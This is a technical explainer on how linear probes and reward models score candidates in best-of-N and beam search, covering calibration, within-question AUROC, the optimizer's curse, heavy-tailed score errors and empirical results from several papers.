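# Distribution shift of probe scores on search-selected candidates

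## How probes score candidates in a search

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and predicts something about the model's output, most often whether an answer is correct. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model contains, but probes now also score candidates in a search. A program samples many answers to one question, scores each with the probe, and returns the answer with the highest score. This takes little compute and often raises accuracy. However, answers rank first partly because the probe scores them too high, so answers that a search returns with a score of 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time, even if 0.9 was accurate for ordinary answers from the same model.

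### From activation to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. The output of one layer at one token position is a vector of numbers called the activation, or hidden state (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*). In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with public weights, this vector has 2,048 entries.

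A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability with one weight per entry (together the vector w) and a constant b:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weighted sum can be any number, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, and the probe had w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.8) and b = −1.0. One answer produces the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9, adding b gives 0.9, and sigmoid(0.9) is about 0.71. Another answer produces (1.0, 1.0, 0.5), which gives −0.3 after adding b and a score of about 0.43. A search with only these two answers would keep the first. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input and b is the same for every answer, the ranking depends only on w·h.

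Finding w and b takes labelled examples. Researchers sample answers to questions with known solutions, mark each answer right or wrong, save its activation, and fit a logistic regression, which looks for weights that give right answers high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this for reasoning models, which often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route within one long trace. They cut each trace where a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked out the answer in each piece and compared it with the true one. They saved the activation from the last layer at the last token of each piece. Their recipe allowed for a small neural network with a hidden layer, but they kept the smallest of the ten best probes in each setting, and many of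 those had no hidden layer and were therefore linear.

A probe's score estimates the property that its training labels record. Mehrafarin and Konstas use the same sigmoid formula, but their label records whether transplanting a saved activation into a run where the model answers without reasoning makes that run's answer correct. This is a different property from the correctness of the original answer.

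Answers to the same question also resemble each other, so a fair test holds out whole questions, not just individual answers. Otherwise, the test can overstate the probe's performance. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier versions of that work had inflated results because rows built from the same source item appeared in both the training and test data.

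### Calibration, ECE and AUROC on ten answers

A probe's scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Scores are calibrated when they are accurate as probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Good ranking means that right answers score higher than wrong ones. Here are ten answers from an imaginary test set, sorted by score.

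| Answer | Probe score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | no |
| B | 0.90 | yes |
| C | 0.85 | yes |
| D | 0.75 | yes |
| E | 0.55 | yes |
| F | 0.45 | no |
| G | 0.40 | yes |
| H | 0.30 | no |
| I | 0.20 | no |
| J | 0.15 | no |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and accuracy after answers are grouped into bins by score. Each bin's gap is the difference between its average score and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, answers A to E have an average score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, so their gap is zero. Answers F to J have an average score of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.20, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Real evaluations use more bins and far more answers.

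AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table has five correct and five incorrect answers, which make 25 correct-incorrect pairs. B, C, D and E each outscore every incorrect answer except A, which gives 16 correctly ranked pairs. G outscores H, I and J, which adds three more. The AUROC is therefore 19/25, or 0.76.

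That is a respectable probe. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) with activations from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 0.82 and 0.05 on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. But if the ten rows are ten attempts at one question and the search keeps the attempt with the highest score, it returns A, which is wrong.

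One unlucky toy example proves little, but it does show a limitation of both measures. They average over the whole table, while a search uses a single row. ECE also weights each bin by the number of answers in it, so large errors in a small bin barely change the total. If the top-scoring 1% of answers fill their own bin and their scores are too high by 0.5, they add only 0.005 to the ECE. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests that risk-averse users look at the maximum calibration error instead, which is the gap in the worst bin. In the table that is 0.10, from the low-scoring half. This measure doesn't reveal the problem with A either, because A's bin has no gap.

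### Best-of-N and beam search

A candidate is any whole or partial answer that a search generates and scores. In best-of-N, the candidates are N complete answers to one question. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses N = 8. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that they differ. The probe, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, scores each solution from activations saved while the model wrote it. The program uses the scores only once, after all eight solutions are complete, to return the one with the highest score.

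Their results for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on GSM8K show how much that choice affects accuracy. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 72.2% of the problems, but the probe selected a correct one on only 48.4%.

Beam search brings the score in much earlier, while the answer is still unfinished. An unfinished answer, from its start up to some step, is a prefix. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, where the scorer is again a probe, define the procedure roughly as follows:

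1. The program holds B prefixes, and the model writes N alternative next steps for each.
2. The probe scores all B × N extended prefixes.
3. The program keeps the B prefixes with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats this until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

In the experiments, B and N are both 5, so the search scores 25 prefixes at every step. Over a ten-step solution, it computes about 250 scores and discards about 200 prefixes. It can discard a sound line of reasoning because of a low score at a single step.

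Neither search changes the model's weights or the probabilities the model assigns to the next token after any given text. Search only chooses among the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the weights so that the model produces high-scoring text more often. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with both methods, using probes that predict whether the model has properly repaired a false claim in its own text. Its best-of-N curves use samples from the original model, before reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about search.

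### Why use a probe at all

The usual alternative to a probe is a reward model, a separate and usually large model that reads the text of an answer and returns a quality score. A process reward model scores each step or unfinished solution. According to Ni and colleagues, typical process reward models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such a model has to read every candidate from the beginning after another model has written it.

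A probe uses activations that the model already computed while generating the answer, so no model has to read the answer again. Li and Zhu estimate that their probe needs about five orders of magnitude fewer arithmetic operations per candidate than a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The probe in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is even smaller, with a few hundred thousand parameters, compared with roughly ten billion for competing reward models. The savings in running time are smaller, but Ni and colleagues still measured speedups between 2.6 and 25 times. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on probe scores for 300 steps of training, and estimated that grading the same outputs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000.

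A probe works on the activations of one model, so each new model needs its own probe, whereas a reward model can score text from any source. Probe scoring also takes little compute, which encourages searching over more candidates (a larger N), and this makes scoring errors more likely to determine which candidate is selected.

### Ordinary samples in testing, the maximum in use

Researchers normally fit a probe, and measure its ECE and AUROC, on model answers that were not selected by score. Guo and colleagues state that the calibration methods they review assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. A search, however, uses the probe to score many candidates and selects only the one with the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the limiting case in which all candidates are equally good, so their scores differ only because of error and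 the search selects the candidate with the largest error in its favour.

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested several scores for verifying reasoning on two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters each, using 32 traces per GSM8K problem. For some of these scores, the accuracy of the selected trace peaked at a small n and then fell as more traces were sampled. Prasad and colleagues, who had checked their probes for AUROC and calibration on held-out samples, instead saw the success rate rise up to 256 samples, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the same model graded its own text. In their setup, a majority vote first decided whether to retract or correct the claim, and the probe chose only among the samples that agreed. The two results do not contradict each other. A rising success rate also does not show that the score is accurate as a probability, because the scores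 of the selected answers can rise faster than their success rate.

"Distribution shift" is the common name for the mismatch between testing and use, but its meaning varies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which concerns text-grading language models rather than probes, uses the term only for a change of prompts. It uses "transport failure" when the prompts stay the same but the responses change in a way that alters what a score means. By that definition, best-of-N causes no distribution shift, because the prompts don't change. The broader usage covers three different changes.

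In the mildest-looking case, the candidates are the same kind the probe was trained on, produced by the same model from the same sort of questions. Each candidate is ordinary on its own, but the search favors those the probe overestimated, so the selected group's scores are too high on average.

Search can also change the mix of questions behind a given score. Suppose that of 100 ordinary answers with scores near 0.8, 80 come from easy questions and are right 90% of the time, while 20 come from hard questions and are right 40% of the time. Then 72 + 8 = 80 are right, so the probe is calibrated at that score. But a search returns one answer for each question, and with enough attempts even a hard question tends to produce an answer that scores near 0.8. If half the returned answers at that score now come from hard questions, only 65% are right, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

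A probe also scores activations that were rare or absent in its training data, because its formula gives a score to any vector. For example, the three-entry probe from earlier gives 0.99999998 to (20, −10, 5), which is ten times the activation that scored 0.71, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. This is likely to be a problem when a probe trained on complete answers has to score prefixes in a beam search.

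Real tests often combine these changes. Zhang and colleagues took probes trained on other datasets and tested them on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, with no search involved. The ECE was between 0.25 and 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. Difficulty may be part of the reason. About 35% of the model's intermediate answers on AIME were right, compared with 77% on MATH, so a probe trained on MATH would score AIME answers too high. But difficulty cannot fully explain the gap, because the probe with the worst ECE was trained on logic puzzles, where the model was right only 44% of the time. That probe still ranked the AIME answers about as well as the AIME-trained one did, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.80. Unfamiliar activations might explain the rest, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the change of questions, and its AIME test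 set had only 30 problems.

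## What choosing the highest score does to its meaning

Even if a probe's errors average to zero over all the answers to a question, its score for the top-ranked answer is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, describes this effect for decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The same arithmetic applies to a search.

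### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures for longer lists of options: the disappointment is 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54. (The 2006 paper put this at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a *Correction to* the paper after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation.)

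Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and its true value is at most as high. So its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

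The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To estimate the size, we can model each candidate's score as its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed across the answers to one question. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, r the share of their variance that comes from quality, and m_N the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

1. The highest of N scores lies σ·m_N above the average score, in expectation.
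2. Among candidates with a given score, the average quality is only r times as far above the average as the score is. This is ordinary regression to the mean.
3. The selected candidate's quality is therefore r·σ·m_N above average, and its score overstates its quality by the rest:

overstatement = (1 − r) · σ · m_N

For N = 64, m_N is about 2.34. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the selected candidate's score is 2.34 above average and its quality is 1.17 above, so half of its lead is error. With r = 0.2, the score is the same but the quality is only 0.47 above average. The overstatement grows slowly with more sampling, as m_N rises from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.77 for sixteen and about 2.83 for 256.

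In this model, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is still right, because no other candidate has a higher expected quality. As N grows, the chosen candidate's expected quality rises, and so does the amount by which its score overstates that quality.

*Decision System Engineering* gives the same formula in different notation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive it and test it on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that does best on a small test. The score is therefore test accuracy, not the output of a probe or reward model. In nine settings, they compared the share of the winner's measured lead that was real with the share the formula implies. The two differed by 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of quality with the observed one. With 16 test questions, only 1% to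 51% of the winner's lead was real. The normal version overestimated the real share where quality had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution.

Hu and Tang separate out errors that all the candidates share, a distinction that matters for probes. If a probe overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, that error cannot change which answer scores highest, but it remains in that answer's score. The r and σ in the formula should therefore come from answers to the same question. An estimate from a test set that mixes questions can be far too high or too low.

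### Scores that stay accurate after selection

Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are right on average for a given true value, so candidates of quality 1 have an average score of 1. Calibration is the reverse condition, that candidates with a score of 1 have an average quality of 1. In the example with r = 0.5, the raw scores meet the first condition but are not calibrated. Halving each score's distance from the average calibrates them. The same candidate still has the highest score, but that score is now 1.17 above average, which matches its quality.

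So there is a kind of score that selection does not spoil. Suppose that, for every question, the probability that an answer is correct given its score equals the score. Then the selected candidate's score is calibrated too. The proof is short:

1. Fix a question and sample N answers independently, with scores S₁ to S_N. The other answers' scores carry no information about whether answer i is correct, so given all N scores, the probability that it is correct is still S_i.
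2. The search chooses by the scores alone, breaking ties at random. Anyone who has seen all the scores learns nothing more about answer i from the fact that it won. Its probability of being correct remains S_i.
3. This holds for every question, so it also holds on average over questions. Of the selected candidates with a score of 0.9, 90% are correct.

Smith and Winkler reached a similar result for Bayesian estimates. As Ben-Haim reports, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean (the expected value given the estimates and a prior) removes the curse. The statistician Philip Dawid explained why in 1994, and Senn (2008) discusses the explanation: a posterior distribution already accounts for all the data, including any that led to the selection. Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that somebody has to supply the prior and the error distribution, and both may be wrong.

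The proof has two conditions that real searches can break. The first is that candidates are independent, which holds for best-of-N sampling. In a beam search, many candidates share a prefix, so one candidate's score can carry information about another's correctness, and each score would have to be calibrated given all the other scores in the beam. The second is that scores are calibrated on every question. ECE pools the questions, and as the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed, ordinary answers scored 0.8 can be correct 80% of the time while answers with the same score selected by a search are correct only 65% of the time. The next section covers this gap between pooled and per-question calibration, which *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also treats as decisive for text-grading models.

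Average calibration can fail badly even without a language model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using statistical models that predict employment. By design, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method, which uses a model to predict the outcomes of the chosen assignment, reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper's mathematical examples show that this can happen even when the models are accurate, stable and calibrated on held-out data, and when separate samples are used for choosing and evaluating. A model can have small errors on the historical data but large ones on combinations that were rare there, and an optimizer picks those combinations whenever the errors make them look good.

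### The part of the score range that a search uses

The normal model assumes that higher scores always mean higher quality. To see what happens when they don't, replace each score by its rank position u, the fraction of the model's answers to that question that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 sits at the edge of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position, which for right-or-wrong answers is the share that are correct. The expected quality of the selected candidate is then

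V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

In the weight N·u^(N−1), the factor u^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 answers all rank below an answer at position u, and the factor N accounts for the fact that any of the N answers could be the winner. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity, which it takes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025).

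A fraction 1 − u^N of selections therefore comes from above position u. For N = 64 and u = 0.99, this is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

| Candidates (N) | Selections from the top 10% of scores | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 23% |

When the highest-scoring of 64 candidates is returned, almost half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. Even large errors in that range barely change a probe's ECE or AUROC.

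The identity also depends on the scores only through their order. Any rescaling that keeps this order can correct what a score means, but it doesn't change V_N or which candidate has the highest score.

Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall with more samples only if Q falls somewhere. They also show that the part of Q that matters depends on the budget, because an extra candidate changes the choice only if it beats the current best, which with N candidates usually sits near position 1 − 1/N. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores therefore has little effect until N approaches a thousand. Even if accuracy rises up to N = 32, it may still fall at larger N, and no finite set of candidates can rule that out.

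Gui and colleagues prove that V_N has no more turns than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V_N does the same, and the search can safely stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, which is too strong, that for any bounded measure of quality, the true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as N grows. Suppose the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score are correct, the top 0.01% are also correct, and all the others are wrong. The identity then gives two turns, with an accuracy of 40% at N = 1, 60% at N = 3, 1% at N = 100 and nearly 100% at N = 100,000.

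### Why the largest errors matter most

Whether Q falls near the top depends largely on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues work this out for scores that equal quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper and a lower limit. The case of right and wrong answers shows the mechanism. Give correct answers a quality of 1 and wrong answers a quality of 0. An answer with score s is then either a correct one with an error of s − 1 or a wrong one with an error of s. If f is the probability density of the errors,

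odds of correct, given s = (odds before seeing the score) × f(s − 1) / f(s)

A high score s is good evidence that an answer is correct if an error of s is much rarer than an error of s − 1. For normal (Gaussian) errors, the ratio of the density at s − 1 to the density at s grows without limit as s rises. For Laplace errors, the ratio stays constant because the density drops by the same factor with each unit. For heavy-tailed errors, the density drops ever more slowly, so the ratio falls back toward 1. The table shows the chance that an answer is correct if half of all answers are. The heavy-tailed column uses Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the other two use errors with a scale of 1.

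| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

In the heavy-tailed column, errors of 49 and 50 are about equally likely, so an answer that scores 50 is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

Best-of-N shows the same patterns, because a larger N produces higher winning scores. With Gaussian errors, accuracy keeps rising toward 100%, though very slowly, while with Laplace errors it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then falls back toward the accuracy of a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy peaks at N = 11 for the heavy-tailed errors in the table, and at N = 22 to 24 for a somewhat lighter tail (5 degrees of freedom).

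A small fraction of heavy-tailed errors is enough to cause the eventual return. If 1 candidate in 10,000 receives a wildly wrong score and all other errors are Gaussian, then at a large enough N the highest score will be one of the wildly wrong ones. Making these errors rarer only raises the N at which they begin to matter, and halving their frequency roughly doubles it.

All of this assumes that errors are equally large on good and bad answers. If they are larger on bad answers, even Gaussian errors can make a search worse than a random pick. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. With equal numbers of each, an answer that scores 2 is more likely right than wrong, by 2.4 to 1. An answer that scores 5 is more likely wrong, by 3.6 to 1, because 5 is four standard deviations above the mean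 for correct answers but only about three and a half above the mean for wrong ones. At high enough scores, nearly all answers come from the group with the wider spread, whatever the difference in means. Gui and colleagues prove the general result that the selected candidate's quality converges to the quality level with the largest error spread.

### Where the wrong answers catch up

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how many candidates this takes. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Writing c for correct and w for wrong, and setting the two maxima equal, gives

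n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

This applies when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the wider spread. With means 1 apart and spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, the exponent is 1 / (2 × 0.16) = 3.125, and n* is about 23.

The formula is an approximation, and Yano and colleagues call n* a crossover scale, not the exact best N. It leaves out the share of answers that are correct, and its estimate of the maximum is crude for small n. Accuracy must also peak before the crossover, because by the time the two maxima are equal, the top-scoring answer is wrong about half the time. With the same numbers and half of all answers correct, the quantile identity gives a peak accuracy of about 67% near N = 8. Accuracy then drops to 59% at N = 64 and 49% at N = 256, slightly worse than a random pick. The formula matched the best N more closely in Yano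 and colleagues' simulations.

Small changes in the spreads also change n* greatly. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.2 instead of 1.4, n* rises from 23 to about 270,000, and no practical search would reach the decline. An estimate of n* from a few dozen scores is therefore very uncertain.

Yano and colleagues also point out that accuracy depends on different properties of the scorer at small and large N. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong answer to the same question more than half the time, which means the AUROC within that question is above 0.5. At large N, accuracy depends on the tails of the score distributions. A scorer can therefore pass any ranking test, improve accuracy over the first few samples, and still reduce it at larger N.

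### Tests on simulated scores and on reward models

The results so far apply to probes as well as other scorers, because the derivations use only scores and correctness. But the distribution of errors varies between scorers, and these two papers measured only text-based reward models, not probes. A probe's equivalent of a reward model's score is the weighted sum w·h + b, before the sigmoid. Unlike the probability, this sum has no upper limit, so large errors are easier to see in it.

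Gui and colleagues first ran simulations, which test the mathematics rather than a real scorer. They combined three distributions of quality with nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, using up to 512 candidates. In the main set of 54 combinations, Gaussian and Laplace errors never produced a clear decline, while the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced one at all six levels of correlation. A better scorer delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95. A very light-tailed t-distribution, with 30 degrees of freedom, showed no decline within 512 candidates, although in theory one should eventually occur.

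Twelve further simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on quality. In the six where good answers had the larger errors, the selected candidate's quality was still at its highest at N = 512. When bad answers had the larger errors, quality clearly declined in four of the six simulations, and in the worst case the selected candidate ended up worse than a random pick. In one of the simulations where quality declined, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

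In the paper's own tests of real reward models, accuracy declined most clearly when a reward model scored answers without being given the question, which is an odd way to use one. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the accuracy curves fell by more than chance could explain. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, where N is the number of answers from which the highest-scoring one is chosen. Accuracy then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 points. The answers in the top 1% of Tulu's scores were 5 points more accurate than the average answer when it was given the question, but 3 points less accurate when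 it was not.

An unfamiliar format may have contributed to Tulu's failure as much as the missing question did. In the failing version, the answer stood alone as if a user had written it. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, Tulu peaked at N = 96, with no clear decline afterwards. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, removing the question caused no clear decline for any of the four reward models. Tulu's failure would also have been partly visible without a tail test, since the share of pairs it ranked correctly dropped from 74% to 58%.

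A broader test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. It covers competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on all five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers scored in the top eighth were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and fell 6 points by N = 32. Three other reward models clearly lowered accuracy from N = 2 on, and the worst, InternLM2-7B, lowered it by 17 points.

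Those three ranked fewer than half of the programming pairs correctly, so they were bad at the task in general, not just at the top of the range. Across the 65 combinations, ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good at predicting where a limit on N would help as the tail statistic that Gui and colleagues propose as a remedy. The simulated case of a good ranker with a bad tail is possible but didn't appear in these data. The wrong programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included a description of the function.

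Yano and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They used six reward models to score a collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often had the wider spread, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually decline as N grows. Accuracy did fall for some combinations. The two findings are compatible, because a pool of 32 answers cannot show a decline that begins at N = 500, and averaging over all the problems in a task can hide the ones where more sampling hurts.

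Neither study gives a safe N for a probe. In the PPE data, the result depended on which model wrote the answers as well as on the scorer. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, those in the top eighth of Eurus's scores were 13 points more accurate than average, while among programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were 13 points less accurate. A probe scores only one model's answers, so it doesn't mix answers from different models, but a good result for one model's probe is weak evidence about another's. The direct check is to sample a few hundred answers per question, label them, and plot the share that are correct against their rank by probe score.

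## Why a calibrated probe can fail to rank answers to the same question

Best-of-N leaves a probe's scores accurate if the probe is calibrated on every question separately, as the proof in the last section showed. The usual test, ECE, is weaker because it pools all the questions. A probe can pass it just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a search choose between answers to the same question.

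### A probe that detects only difficulty

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets easy questions right in 90% of samples and hard ones in 10%. The probe outputs either "high" or "low". It outputs "high" for 90% of samples from easy questions and 10% of samples from hard ones, whether or not the sample is right.

On ordinary samples, this probe looks good. Out of 1,000 easy samples, 900 get "high" and 810 of those are right. Out of 1,000 hard samples, 100 get "high" and 10 of those are right. So 820 of the 1,000 "high" samples are right, or 82%, and by the same arithmetic 18% of the "low" samples are right. If the probe's two scores are 0.82 and 0.18, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.82.

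With best-of-16 and random tie-breaking, an easy question is almost certain to produce at least one "high" candidate. A hard question produces none with probability 0.9^16, about 19%, so about 81% of hard questions also produce one. From 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, the search returns about 1,815 "high" answers, of which 900 + 81 = 981 are right, so the accuracy of "high" answers is now 54%.

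| Candidates (N) | Hard questions with a "high" candidate | Returned "high" answers that are right | All returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 54% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

Overall accuracy stays at 50% because the probe's score is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same question. But the average score of the returned answers rises from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.76 with sixteen, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think the search was working.

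Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Write the chance that an answer is right as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of right divided by the probability of wrong. For an answer to question q with activation h,

log-odds(correct | h, q) = log-odds(correct | q) + log( f(h | correct, q) / f(h | wrong, q) )

where f is the probability density of activations. The first term is the difficulty of the question. It is about +2.2 for the easy questions here and −2.2 for the hard ones, and it is the same for every candidate. The second term is the evidence about this particular answer, which is zero in the example. Only the second term can tell a search which candidate to keep. A probe fitted to pooled answers improves its predictions by estimating either term, and when questions differ a lot in difficulty, most of the improvement comes from the first.

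Calibration on each question would not fix the ranking. A probe that gave exactly 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one would be calibrated on every question, and its scores would stay accurate after selection, but the search would still pick at random among answers to the same question. The probe in the example is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because its score varies at random between answers to one question.

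### Measuring the ranking inside a question

Within-question AUROC measures how well a probe ranks answers to the same question, which is what a search relies on. A question with seven right and three wrong answers has 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Its AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting half. The probe's overall value is the average over questions, excluding those whose answers are all right or all wrong, since they have no such pairs. In the example, the within-question AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

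Pooled AUROC gives very little weight to comparisons between answers to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. About 73% of Qwen3-14B's 10,000 answers were right, which makes nearly 20 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Only 266 questions had both kinds of answer, and ten answers to one question can form at most 25 such pairs. So at most 6,650 pairs, or 0.03% of the total, compared answers to the same question. A probe could rank all of them wrong with no visible change in its pooled AUROC.

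### A calibrated probe that selects no better than a vote

Xi's team tested linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a short answer. The probe used the activation at the last token before the answer, from layer 24 of 40 in Qwen and layer 20 of 34 in Ministral. The training set had nearly 10,000 graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, or about one per question. The tests covered held-out TriviaQA questions and three other factual benchmarks not used in training. For the selection test, the models wrote 32 answers per question.

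These are the results for Qwen. In the oracle column, a question counts as solved if any of the 32 answers is right, so no selection method can score higher.

| Benchmark | ECE | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | One sample | Probe's choice of 32 | Majority vote of 32 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
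| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

On the first two benchmarks, the calibration is very good, and the pooled AUROC is above 0.9. But given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher only 65% of the time, averaged over the questions from all four benchmarks. For Ministral, the figure was 64%, and the ECE on TriviaQA was 0.023.

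The probe's choice beat a single sample by about five points on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions and by less than two on the others. A majority vote, which returns the most common answer and needs no probe, did about as well. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the two methods were within 1.1 points except on NQ-open with Qwen, where the vote was 3.4 points ahead. Both were far below the oracle in all eight. The similar results make sense because answer frequency, with a within-question AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral, ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the probe did.

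Choosing a different layer would not have fixed the probe's ranking. On TriviaQA, its selection accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers of Qwen. Moving the probe to a different token would not have helped much either. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last token of the answer, and the one they used was always close to the best. An activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so a probe placed before the answer would have to give equal scores to two samples with identical reasoning but different answers. In practice, though, the reasoning differs between samples and often names the answer already. The training data may matter more, because it had about one answer per question and so almost no examples of a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

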